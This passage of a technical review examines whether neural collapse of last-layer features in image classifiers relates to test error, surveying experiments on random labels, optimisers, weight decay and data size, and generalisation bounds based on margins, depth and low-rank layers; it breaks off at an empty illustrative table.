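The difference between real and random labels may show up in earlier layers rather than in the last one. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a network's effective depth as the earliest layer at which choosing the nearest class mean correctly classifies all or nearly all training examples. They found that effective depth grows steadily with the share of random labels, because a network can separate real classes early but needs more layers to memorise random labels. They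 conclude that we cannot tell from the presence of collapse whether a network generalises, though the two may be indirectly related.

Even with correct labels, collapse does not determine test accuracy. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* also reports results for ResNet18 trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and LBFGS (a method that uses approximate second derivatives). All three optimisers drove the four collapse metrics towards zero, but the resulting networks had notably different test accuracy. Infinitely many networks give the same features to the training images but different features to other images, and the choice of optimiser affects which one training finds.

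*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that training produces both collapse and low test error when the classes are well separated in the input. The proof relies on this assumption about the data, which random labels violate completely.

### Generalisation without collapse

Hui and colleagues' example of generalisation without train collapse is a network trained for less than one epoch. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) provide the evidence that such networks do well in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They trained two copies of each network for the same number of steps, one with 100 passes through 50,000 images and the other with a single pass through 5 million. CIFAR-10 is too small for this, so they used an image generator to produce 6 million similar pictures and labelled them with an accurate classifier. The two copies ended with similar test performance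 for a range of standard architectures. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, the difference was often within 3%. They measured performance by the probability a network gave to the wrong classes, because this tends to differ less between the copies than the error rate does.

This disproves the claim that train collapse is necessary, but it does not show that the terminal phase is useless. Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training both copies once the copy trained on repeated images reached 1% training error, whereas Papyan and colleagues put the start of the terminal phase at 0.1% for most datasets. The networks that matched the single-pass copies had therefore barely entered the terminal phase, if at all, and had little time to collapse.

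Han and colleagues tested necessity more directly by preventing collapse during ordinary training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

$$\text{cross-entropy} - \lambda\cdot\text{NCC},$$

where NCC is their clustering measure, which is small when classes are tight and far apart. Subtracting it rewards the network for spreading its features. NCC dropped briefly and then rose for the rest of training, and the angles between the class means moved well away from those of a simplex. Training and validation accuracy stayed the same as without the extra term.

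This is better evidence than the single-pass argument, since the two networks differ only in the extra term. Its weakness is that NCC counts spread in every direction, so a network can easily raise it by spreading its features in directions that the final layer ignores, without changing any decisions. The spread that does affect decisions may have stayed small. If so, the experiment removed a harmless part of collapse and left the useful part in place.

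### Measurements on five image datasets

Hui and colleagues tested ordinary networks by training three architectures on each of five datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The architectures were ResNet18 (ResNet50 for STL-10), DenseNet201 and VGG11 with batch normalisation. Each network trained without data augmentation for 80,000 steps of 128 images, about 205 passes through CIFAR-10, and reached zero training error and a training loss below 0.00001.

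No experiment can run for infinite time, so they tracked a variance ratio for each definition. For train collapse, they used the ratio of traces on the training images, and for strong test collapse, the same ratio on the test images. For weak test collapse, they ignored the labels and used k-means clustering to find the $C$ centres that best fit the test features, then measured how far each test image's features lay from the nearest centre.

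They applied all three measures to a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The training variance fell towards zero, but neither test variance did. The weak test variance was smaller than the strong one, as expected, since the weak version lets the algorithm choose the centres freely. Because the two behaved similarly, they plotted only the strong version for the other networks. For every dataset and architecture, the test variance levelled off far above the training variance.

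Collapse on the training data was less universal than the theory suggests. The training variance was not always close to zero on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. Hui and colleagues single out VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where it remained non-negligible. In some preliminary runs, adding randomness such as dropout sped up the collapse.

Kothapalli objects that "collapsed" has no agreed threshold. Hui and colleagues count the test variance of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as a failure to collapse, but it is about as large as the training variance that Papyan and colleagues count as collapse for ResNet152 on ImageNet. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that on training data alone, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance ranges from around 0.0001 on MNIST to more than 1 on the original study's reduced ImageNet set.

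The objection is fair against the claim that test collapse "does not occur", because that claim depends on the threshold chosen for collapse. It does not affect the comparison between training and test variance within one network. Kothapalli notes a similar gap on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where a related variance measure was about ten times larger on test images than on training images.

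### More data, less train collapse

Hui and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. They trained ResNet18 on 12,500, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, and VGG11 on subsets of FashionMNIST, and stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.000001. With more data, the test variance went down and the training variance went up, so the networks with the least collapse on the training data had the most collapse on the test data. These networks also generalised best.

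This means train collapse can't be used to compare networks trained on different amounts of data, because the ranking would be backwards. But the result is weak evidence that train collapse does harm. The size of the training set can explain both trends, since more data improves test performance and more images are harder to map onto a few points. Testing whether collapse itself matters requires comparing networks trained on the same data.

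Hui and colleagues measured how far each network had collapsed when they stopped training it. They caution that if train collapse holds in the limit, training variance would eventually go to zero for every training set size, and the trend across sizes would disappear. They compare this limiting variance to training error, which is zero for any sufficiently large network and so does not predict test error. The trend in test variance should remain, because they expect the limiting test variance to fall as the training set grows.

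### Why test variance follows test error

In the same experiment, test collapse and generalisation both improved with more data. Hui and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of a link between them, because the two quantities are hardly separate, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the class means of new examples form a simplex, each at distance $r$ from the global mean, and the network chooses the nearest mean. The squared distance between any two means is then $\frac{2C}{C-1}r^2$. A misclassified example is closer to another class's mean than to its own, so it lies at least half that distance from its own mean. Its squared distance from its own mean is therefore at least $\frac{C}{2(C-1)}r^2$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of new examples is misclassified, the average over all examples cannot be less than $\varepsilon$ times this amount. Dividing by the between-class variance $r^2$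 gives

$$\text{test variance ratio} \;\ge\; \frac{C}{2(C-1)}\,\varepsilon .$$

With ten classes, the error rate is at most 1.8 times the test variance ratio. A ratio of 0.01 therefore guarantees an error rate below 2%, and an error rate of 10% means the ratio is above 0.055. Sakamoto and Sato proved a similar upper bound on test error without assuming a simplex.

A network can have low test error without its test features collapsing, because the features can vary widely in directions that the final layer ignores without causing any errors. Hui and colleagues say that lower test error in some sense requires lower test variance, but this is true only of the variance that affects decisions.

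By this calculation, the strong test variance on CIFAR-10 in the five-dataset experiment could not have approached zero however long the ResNets trained, because without augmentation they misclassify about one test image in ten. It stayed above zero largely because the networks make mistakes. For example, if a ten-class network with one-hot features makes 10% errors, spread evenly over the wrong classes, its weak test variance is zero but its strong test variance is 0.27. With 1% errors, the strong variance falls to 0.023. Only the weak variance adds information beyond the error rate, by showing that the features of new images also lie between the clusters.

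Kothapalli points to a pattern in published CIFAR-10 measurements that fits this account. The measurements use the pairwise variance measure from *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. In a fully connected network, the measure settled at about 0.5 on test images, and the nearest-mean rule classified about 60% of them correctly. Earlier in training, when the rule classified about 60% of the training images correctly, the measure on those images was also about 0.5. In a convolutional network with about 85% test accuracy, the measure was about 0.25. The spread of the features appears to vary with accuracy on whichever images one measures, so a low test variance is closer to a restatement of good performance than an explanation of it.

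In one example from Sakamoto and Sato, tightening the training features also seems to tighten those of new examples. They trained a small four-layer network on MNIST, starting from weights eight times their normal size, a known way to produce grokking. Once the network had fitted its training set, it separated the training examples of two digits, but new examples of those digits were so spread out that many fell on the wrong side of the decision boundary. By step 100,000, the training examples had contracted almost to points. The new examples had contracted too, though less, and test accuracy had reached 88%.

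In further runs with different weight decay strengths, the training variance fell at about the time test accuracy rose, and both happened earlier when weight decay was stronger. Collapse therefore partly carried over to new data. But 88% is low for MNIST, where ordinary networks exceed 99%, and the enlarged starting weights make this case unusual. The timing also differs from Han and colleagues' grokking experiment on modular arithmetic, where collapse began earlier.

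## What theorems say about collapse and test error

Most theorems about neural collapse use the unconstrained features model (UFM), which implies nothing about test error. Its features are free variables that do not depend on the inputs, so its solution gives no way to compute features for a new image.

The solution is also the same for correct and random labels, because the only information about the data in the problem is the number of examples in each class. Wide networks collapsed on random labels too, where good generalisation is impossible. A valid theorem that bounds test error must hold for random labels as well, so it cannot derive a low test error from the collapse of the training features alone. It must also use something that differs between real and random labels, and the theorems below differ mainly in what they use.

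Most of them are generalisation bounds, which put a ceiling on test error that holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. The ceiling usually consists of the training error plus a term that grows with the flexibility of the networks considered and shrinks with the number of examples. A common measure of flexibility is the Rademacher complexity

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i),$$

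where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. It is high if the class $\mathcal F$ contains a function that fits almost any random pattern of signs. A bound above 1 is called vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 1. Even a bound below 1 is only a ceiling, and a lower ceiling does not imply a lower error.

### Larger margins

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, try to explain why test accuracy rises in the terminal phase. Their explanation uses the margin, which is the gap between an example's score for its own class and its score for another. The smallest margin in the training set is

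$$p_{\min} = \min_i\ \min_{c\neq y_i}\ \langle w_{y_i}-w_c,\ h_i\rangle .$$

They prove within the UFM that this margin goes to infinity if the cross-entropy goes to zero. The main step is the inequality

$$\log\left(1+e^{-p_{\min}}\right)\ \le\ \text{total loss},$$

which holds because the example with the smallest margin contributes at least this much on its own. A total loss of 0.01 therefore implies a margin of at least 4.6, and a loss of 0.0001 implies at least 9.2. Gao and colleagues conclude that late training turns the final layer into a kind of support vector machine, a classifier that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the smallest margin did keep rising as the loss fell.

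A second theorem connects margins to test error. With $n$ examples in each of $C$ classes and zero training error, it has the form

$$P(\text{error}) \ \lesssim\ \frac1C\sum_{c}\sum_{c'\neq c}\left(\frac{\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)}{\gamma_{c,c'}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log\log_2(4K/\gamma_{c,c'})}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\gamma_{c,c'}$ is the margin between classes $c$ and $c'$, $\mathcal F$ is the set of score differences that the networks can compute, and $K$ is the largest absolute value any of them can take. The proof applies an older two-class bound to every pair of classes and adds the results, since an error means at least one wrong class scores higher than the right one. Once the training error is zero, only the margins can still improve, and larger margins lower the bound.

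But a margin can grow without any real change in the classifier. Doubling the final weights doubles every margin without changing any decision. It also doubles the score differences that $\mathcal F$ has to contain, so $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$ doubles and the ratio stays the same. The growth in the first theorem could come entirely from this scaling. The second theorem also requires that no margin exceed $K$, so a network whose margins go to infinity must eventually leave any class to which the theorem applies. To explain the rise in test accuracy, one would have to show that margins grow relative to the size of the network. The first theorem also leaves out weight decay, which keeps the cross-entropy from reaching zero.

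The bound is also weak numerically. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, the square-root term comes to 0.11 even if every margin is as large as $K$ allows. A term for 95% confidence, omitted under the symbol $\lesssim$, adds another 0.25. The bound therefore cannot fall below about 35%, even without the Rademacher complexity. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class and ten times as many classes, the square-root term alone is at least 3.7.

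This argument depends only modestly on collapse. Collapse can increase the smallest margin by pulling stray examples towards their class mean, but features can also have large margins while spreading widely in directions that the final layer ignores.

### Which class takes which corner

The metrics for NC1 to NC4 do not change if we rotate the simplex or exchange the classes at its corners. Gao and colleagues asked whether the test error does. They assume that the feature map is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving an input by some distance moves its features by at most $L$ times that distance. Take a new image of class $c$ and its nearest training image of the same class. If the distance between them is less than

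$$\frac{\gamma_{c,c'}}{L\,\lVert w_c-w_{c'}\rVert}$$

for every other class $c'$, the features cannot have moved far enough to cross a boundary, and the network classifies the new image correctly. The rest of the proof bounds the chance that the nearest training image is further away. This depends on the covering number, the number of balls of that radius needed to cover all possible images of the class.

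Swapping the classes changes the theorem's guarantee only if the margins differ between pairs of classes. In an exact simplex all the margins are equal, so the guarantee is the same for every assignment. Gao and colleagues therefore rely on collapse being imperfect, and they found that margins varied widely between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes during the terminal phase. The guarantee also depends on covering numbers, which grow exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the theorem is of little use for images.

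They offer another theorem to avoid this problem, but it guarantees nothing. The proof requires the smallest margin, divided by $\lVert w_c-w_{c'}\rVert$, to exceed $\sqrt n$. This ratio is at most $\rho$, the length of the longest feature vector, so $\rho$ must also exceed $\sqrt n$. The guaranteed accuracy is 1 minus several penalties, one of which is $2d\,e^{-n/(8d^2\rho^2)}$, where $d$ is the feature dimension. When $\rho>\sqrt n$, this penalty is greater than 1.7 for every $d$, so the guaranteed accuracy is negative.

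To test the idea, Gao and colleagues fixed the final layer as a simplex before training. They then trained the rest of the network ten times from the same random seed, each time assigning the classes to different corners. They did the same with ten rotations of the simplex. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy differed, which the researchers call "non-conservative generalization".

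Every pair of corners in a simplex is equally far apart, so no assignment of classes to corners can place cats closer to dogs than to vehicles. That was the kind of difference suggested to make some assignments suit the data better. Exchanging corners only rotates or reflects the simplex. The networks had an extra linear layer immediately before the classifier, so rotating the classifier affects training in exactly the same way as applying the opposite rotation to that layer's random starting weights. The ten runs thus amount to ten different random starts for one layer. Networks with different random starts usually differ a little in test accuracy, and the experiment does not compare that variation with the variation across its ten runs.

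The assignment could matter more when there are too few feature dimensions for a simplex. Some classes can then lie closer together than others, so it may help to put similar classes next to each other. A simplex for ten classes needs nine dimensions, and Gao and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with six dimensions.

### Bounds that improve with more data

*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* relies on the size of the training set. For two classes $i$ and $j$, it measures collapse by

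$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_i+\mathrm{Var}_j}{2\,\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the mean squared distance of a class's features from their mean. Write $V_{\text{train}}$ for its value on the training examples and $V_{\text{new}}$ for its value on the whole distribution from which they came. The theorem states that, with high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}} \le (V_{\text{train}}+B)(1+A)^2 .$$

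The terms $A$ and $B$ depend on two gaps between the training features and the features of new examples in each class. The gap $\varepsilon_1$ is the distance between their means, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the difference in their mean squared length. $A$ is the sum of the two classes' $\varepsilon_1$ divided by the distance between the class means. $B$ is the average of $\varepsilon_2+2\lVert\mu\rVert\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_1^2$ over the two classes, divided by the squared distance between the classes' training means. The proof uses the fact that a variance is the mean squared length minus the squared length of the mean, so if both are nearly the same on new examples as on the training examples, the variance is too.

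For ReLU networks with bounded weights, both gaps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples per class. Suppose the training features have collapsed completely, the class means have length 0.7 and are 1 apart, and all the gaps are 0.05. The theorem guarantees that $V_{\text{new}}$ is at most 0.15. With a hundred times more data, the gaps fall to 0.005 and the bound falls to 0.012.

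Longer training could not have produced this improvement, because $V_{\text{train}}$ was already zero. This is the objection about the order of limits. If training time goes to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, as in Hui and colleagues' definition of test collapse, the bound levels off above zero, or rises if the weights keep growing. If the number of examples goes to infinity first, the gap between training and test error also closes, whether or not the features have collapsed. Small gaps and a small $V_{\text{train}}$ do not necessarily occur together, since the training features in Hui and colleagues' experiments collapsed less when there was more data.

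A network that has memorised random labels has a $V_{\text{train}}$ near zero but a large $V_{\text{new}}$, so its gaps, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, must be large. $V_{\text{train}}$ is equally small for real labels, so the bound differs between the two cases only because of these gaps.

The same paper also shows that, with $k$ classes, classifying by the nearest class mean has an expected error of at most $16(k-1)V_{\text{new}}(1+1/m)$. For ten classes, this bound is below 1 only if $V_{\text{new}}$ is below 0.007. The convolutional network with about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a $V_{\text{new}}$ of about 0.25, which gives a bound of 36, while its true error was 0.15. The bound is much tighter if each class's features spread equally in all directions, but this assumption is doubtful for CIFAR-10 because some pairs of classes are confused more often than others.

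A further theorem extends the argument to classes absent from training. It treats each class as a random draw from a large population of classes, just as the previous theorem treated each image as a draw from its class. The difference between training classes and new ones shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt l$, where $l$ is the number of training classes. But the bound also divides by powers of the smallest distance between any two class means, across all classes in the population and all networks under consideration, so a single pair of nearly identical classes can make it useless.

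Galanti, György and Hutter revised their approach a year later in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), acknowledging that their earlier assumptions about feature maps "may be difficult to justify in practical situations". They now study the error of a nearest-mean classifier that estimates each class mean from a few examples, and no longer claim that collapse itself carries over to new examples and classes. The classifier's error is low on the training data if the features have collapsed, and they prove that this error carries over first to new examples and then to new classes. They call their bounds "typically loose", though the bounds remain meaningful when a new class has only a handful of examples.

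### Theorems that include the inputs

*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* replaces the free features with an actual network. Its features come from an infinitely wide layer of neurons,

$$h(x)=\mathbb E\left[a\,\sigma(u^\top x)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function and the average runs over the neurons' input weights $u$ and output weights $a$. A linear layer $W$ then produces the scores. Training minimises squared error with weight decay and a small amount of noise.

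The paper proves that NC1 holds approximately wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, provided that $W$ is not close to singular. The reasoning has two parts. Features can only affect the scores through the directions that the weight vectors span. In all other directions, weight decay shrinks the features and the loss does nothing to oppose it, so at a point where the gradient is nearly zero almost nothing is left there. Within the spanned directions, a small loss means that $WH\approx Y$, where $H$ holds the training features and $Y$ the labels. Together these give

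$$H \approx W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}Y ,$$

up to a constant factor. Each column on the right depends only on the example's label, so all examples of a class have nearly the same features. A further theorem shows that gradient-based training does reach such points if it lasts long enough and the regularisation is weak.

This explains train collapse better than the UFM does, since the features now depend on the inputs. But the proof allows any labels, including random ones, so it implies nothing about test error. For that, the paper adds the assumption that the classes are linearly separable in the input. For each class $k$ there must be a vector $\hat u_k$, no longer than some constant, with

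$$\hat u_k^\top x \ge \tau \ \text{ for inputs of class } k, \qquad \hat u_k^\top x < -\tau \ \text{ for all others}.$$

Training now has two stages. It first finds the best neurons for a fixed $W$ and then adjusts everything together. With $n$ training examples, $q$ classes and a target $\delta_0$ for the NC1 metric, the test error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$C_{10}\log\left(\frac{C_{11}\,n}{\delta_0}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}}+6q\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

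and NC1 falls to $\delta_0$ or below for almost all sufficiently late times. The constants $C_{10}$ and $C_{11}$ do not depend on $n$.

The proof derives the low test error from separability. A network with a fixed number of neurons can nearly fit separable data, so the complexity of the trained network hardly grows as examples are added, and a standard Rademacher argument then bounds the test error. Collapse follows from the separate argument about loss and gradient. The theorem therefore shows that collapse and low test error occur together under these conditions, but it gives no reason to think that collapse lowers the error. A smaller $\delta_0$ makes the bound slightly larger, because stronger collapse requires weaker regularisation.

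Linear separability is also a strong assumption. It means that a linear classifier applied directly to the inputs could separate the classes, which is not true of most photograph datasets. With ten classes, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the term $6q\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/n}$ alone is 0.52.

*Beyond Unconstrained Features* examines when a small ReLU network can collapse. A two-layer network can collapse only if, for each class, some neuron outputs the same positive value on every training example of that class and zero on all the others. This is impossible at any width if the classes are not linearly separable. It is always possible if the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as training examples. With three layers and a sufficiently wide first layer, collapse is possible for any dataset of unit-length inputs in which no two are parallel. These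 results assume a training loss that penalises the size of the features and of the last layer's weights, but not the weights of earlier layers. They apply to solutions with the lowest possible loss, which training may not find.

The paper then tests whether collapse implies low error, using two-neuron classifiers on two classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. When the noise is low, there is a collapsed classifier whose error shrinks like $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples per class. When the input dimension is at least $2n\log n$, collapse is possible at any noise level, but every collapsed two-neuron classifier has an error close to 50% if the noise is high enough.

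The theorem proves that train collapse is not sufficient for good generalisation. It does not show that collapse makes generalisation worse, because no classifier could do well on such noisy data. For instance, with 1,000 examples per class, 14,000 dimensions and $\sigma = 5\lVert\mu\rVert$, the theorem's lower bound on the error is at most 42.5%, while the best possible classifier has an error of 42.1%.

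Simulations in the same paper suggest how collapse and test error could still be correlated. When $\lVert\mu\rVert$ was 1 and $\sigma$ was 0.18, stochastic gradient descent brought NC1 below 0.0001 in all but one of the dimensions tried. With $\sigma$ at 0.8 or more, NC1 stayed much higher, and adding dimensions did not lower it. Noisy data lead to less collapse in practice and also raise test error, so collapse and test error would vary together across datasets even if neither affected the other.

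### Depth

The most informative numbers come from a bound on test error that uses the earlier layers. Galanti and colleagues derived it from their observation about random labels. They defined effective depth as the earliest layer at which the nearest-mean rule fits the training data. The bound compares the effective depth of a trained network with the depth needed to fit partly wrong labels.

The argument splits the data into two halves, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and trains a network on $S_1$ only. Now label $S_2$ with the network's own predictions, mistakes included. The network should separate this combined dataset at about its effective depth, so fitting that many wrong labels cannot require more layers than that. Next, guess an error rate $p$, change a share $p$ of the correct labels in $S_2$ at random, and find the smallest depth at which any network of this type can separate the result. If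 it is greater than the trained network's effective depth, the network must have made fewer mistakes than the guess. Averaged over many splits, the bound is roughly

$$\text{test error} \ \le\ p + P(\text{effective depth} \ge \text{depth needed for a share } p \text{ of wrong labels}).$$

The table compares the estimated bound with the measured test error and with the smallest of five older bounds based on the size of the weights. All values are fractions, so 1 means every answer is wrong.

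| Dataset and number of layers | Test error | Depth bound | Smallest older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 0.0075 | 0.10 | 3,948 |
| FashionMNIST, 10 | 0.0996 | 0.20 | 40,230 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 0.2659 | 0.66 | 94,833 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 0.2648 | 0.53 | about 100 million |

The depth bound is below 1 in every row and does not get worse as the network gets deeper, while the older bounds grow rapidly. On CIFAR-10, the depth bound is at least twice the true error, though random guessing would give an error of 0.90.

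These values depend on two assumptions that the data may not satisfy. The first is that the network's mistakes fall evenly on all images and all wrong classes. Galanti and colleagues consider this nearly true for CIFAR-10, but confusions between cats and dogs are a clear exception. The second is that fitting more wrong labels takes at least as much depth as fitting fewer. The bound includes terms for the chance that either assumption fails, but the values in the table are calculated with these terms set to zero.

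The depth needed for wrong labels is another weak point. It is a minimum over every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can search them all. An estimate from trained networks can only be too high, which makes the bound look better than it is. The bound is also sensitive to the guess for $p$. For MNIST, it is 0.10 with $p=0.1$ but 1.05 with $p=0.05$.

The bound has little practical use as a predictor because it needs a set of labelled examples, $S_2$, that the network has not trained on, and one could measure the network's error on $S_2$ directly. It is interesting as an explanation. It passes the random-label check because fitting random labels takes more layers, even though the last layer collapses with both true and random labels. To the extent that the bound works, it links generalisation to how early in the network the classes separate, rather than to how tightly the last-layer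 features cluster.

### Rank

Collapse also makes the last-layer features low-dimensional. If the means of $C$ classes form a simplex, the centred features span only $C-1$ dimensions, and the weight matrices near the end of the network can have low rank. An $h \times h$ matrix has $h^2$ free entries, but one of rank $r$ can be written as the product of two thin matrices with about $2hr$ entries in total. Fewer free entries make the network less flexible, which should give a tighter bound on test error.

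Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, prove a bound of this kind. For a network with $L$ layers of width $h$ and rank $r$, trained on $m$ examples, the gap between training and test error is of order

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^L \lVert W_i\rVert_2\right) C_1^L\, L\, r\sqrt{\frac hm},$$

where $\lVert W_i\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a vector. Older proofs remove one layer at a time and pick up a factor from each, so the ranks multiply. Pinto and colleagues use a chain rule for Gaussian complexity, a close relative of Rademacher complexity. It involves the diameter of the set of outputs that a stack of layers can produce, and they show that the layer with the lowest rank limits this diameter. The ranks therefore no longer multiply.

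The constant $C_1$ still makes the bound grow exponentially with depth. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that $C_1$ is at least 11, so ten layers multiply the bound by about 26 billion. The remaining factors are also too large. With ten layers of width 512 and rank 9, and 50,000 examples, $Lr\sqrt{h/m}$ alone is about 9.

Ledent and colleagues avoid the exponential constant. They measure each layer partly by its number of free entries and partly by the size of its weights, using the mixture that gives the best result. When the ranks are low, the number of examples needed is of order $hrL^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For the network just described, this is about 460,000, compared with 26 million if the matrices have full rank. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the true requirement is higher than 460,000 because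 the estimate leaves out constants and logarithms. The estimate also assumes that every layer has rank 9, while neural collapse concerns only the end of the network.

Training on random labels produces the same simplex in the last layer, with the same $C-1$ dimensions, so a low rank there cannot distinguish a network that generalises from one that has memorised noise. Any distinction would have to come from the ranks or norms of earlier layers. Ledent and colleagues note that some researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds for practical networks by other means, such as compressing the trained network.

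## Do classifiers with more collapse do better on new data?

The theorems give little reason to think that collapse itself lowers test error, but it could still be a useful sign of low test error among the networks people train in practice. Checking this requires measuring collapse and test error in the same networks, and ideally changing collapse while keeping everything else fixed. Researchers have found several ways to change collapse, but they often don't report test accuracy.

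### Changing the optimiser

The largest set of runs comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained two small image networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They tried 108 combinations of learning rate, momentum and weight decay for each of six optimisers. About 2,500 runs reached 99% training accuracy. The table gives their results for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST in one standard configuration. Signum is an optimiser that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient.

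| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC1 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | decoupled | 0.30 | 1.40 |

Zhao and colleagues do not list test accuracies beside these values. Their main evidence on accuracy comes from the experiment that gradually turned AdamW into Adam. This change strengthened collapse but barely affected validation accuracy. The result calls for caution, partly because MNIST left little room for improvement.

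Some of the change in NC3 could not have affected accuracy, because the common vector that AdamW leaves in the final weights does not alter any prediction. Suppose a final layer matches the class means exactly except for such a vector, which makes up 23% of the layer's squared length. NC3, measured as the distance between the rescaled weights and means, would then be 0.49, the same as in the best-aligned AdamW run.

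The other is that the experiment probably changed the strength of regularisation too. It kept the sum of the two weight decay coefficients fixed, but the same coefficient can have very different effects in the two forms. This is easiest to see for SGD. The cross-entropy gradients of the weight vectors add up to zero over the classes, so only weight decay can shrink the sum of the weight vectors. With learning rate $\eta$, decay $\lambda$ and momentum $\beta$, the sum after $t$ steps is

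$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t\, s_0 \ \text{ (decoupled)}, \qquad \text{roughly } \left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{1-\beta}\right)^t s_0 \ \text{ (coupled)},$$

where $s_0$ is its starting value. Take $\eta = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and hold the learning rate constant for 200 passes through FashionMNIST. Decoupled decay leaves 63% of the sum, while coupled decay leaves less than 1%. Neither formula involves the data, so this part of collapse proceeds in the same way with random labels.

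The difference is harder to calculate for Adam because this optimiser divides the penalty by the recent size of the gradients. Zhao and colleagues suspected that decoupling weakens weight decay, so they tried much larger values for AdamW in their main runs. A change in regularisation could therefore have hidden a small positive or negative effect of collapse on accuracy in the AdamW-to-Adam experiment.

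They also trained small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. The highest test accuracy in any run was 83.67%, with AdamW, so an optimiser that tends not to produce full collapse can still achieve the best test accuracy. But this is only one run, and they do not report its collapse values or the best accuracy of the other optimisers.

### Changing the architecture and the amount of regularisation

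Rupa measured how ordinary training choices affect when collapse occurs. The networks in the table are fully connected with ReLU activations, and were trained on MNIST with cross-entropy for 200 epochs, then with squared error. The last column gives the average epoch at which the ratio of traces fell below 0.01.

| Setting | Values tried | Epoch of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 383, 327, 310, 257 |
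| Hidden layers | 5, 7 | 297, 340 |
| Weight decay | 0.00001, 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 | 380, 290, 297, never |

If we stopped training the four networks of different widths at epoch 300, normally only the widest would have collapsed. If wider networks also had lower test error, collapse would seem to predict lower test error, even though all four networks collapse with further training. The relationship between collapse and weight decay is not monotonic. At the highest weight decay, NC1 plateaued at about 0.03.

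The activation function also affected how low NC1 went. Networks with SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, levelled off near 0.05 and did not reliably go lower.

Rupa also found that the average length of the last-layer features at the moment of collapse is nearly constant for a given architecture and dataset. For the five-layer networks on MNIST, it was about 1.05 whatever the weight decay. To test whether this length triggers collapse, Rupa multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 before the squared-error phase, which changed the average feature length from 16 to 5 or 49. All the networks still collapsed, at lengths between 1.05 and 1.10, and the time of collapse did not change significantly. The length therefore reaches its final value as the network collapses, but does not cause the collapse.

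A short calculation suggests that this length carries little information about test error. Assume full collapse in the UFM with $C$ classes, and let the features and the weight vectors have the same length $r$. The squared error plus the penalty for each class is

$$(r^2-1)^2+\frac{r^4}{C-1}+\lambda r^2, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{C}\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)} .$$

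For ten classes and weak weight decay, $r$ is about 0.95, close to the measured 1.05. The result depends on the number of classes and the scale of the targets, but not on the images or whether their labels are correct. The calculation does not explain every network, since ResNet-20 collapsed on MNIST at a length of 5.87.

Rupa makes no claim about generalisation. The study reports only one test accuracy, 98.8%, for a vision transformer on MNIST. That model's NC1 levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021.

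### How a correlation across networks can mislead

Weight decay, longer training and larger networks can each increase collapse and lower test error. In Zhao and colleagues' runs with SGD on FashionMNIST, NC1 was still about 0.2 after 2,000 epochs without weight decay, but fell to about 0.02 in 200 epochs with it. Weight decay often lowers test error too.

The made-up table below shows how this affects a correlation. A researcher trains three small networks briefly with weak weight decay and three large networks for longer with stronger weight decay. Within each group, the networks differ only in a choice that affects collapse. The last two columns give two possible outcomes for test error, in per cent.

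| Network | Weight decay | Epochs | Width | NC1 | Test error, outcome 1 | Test error, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
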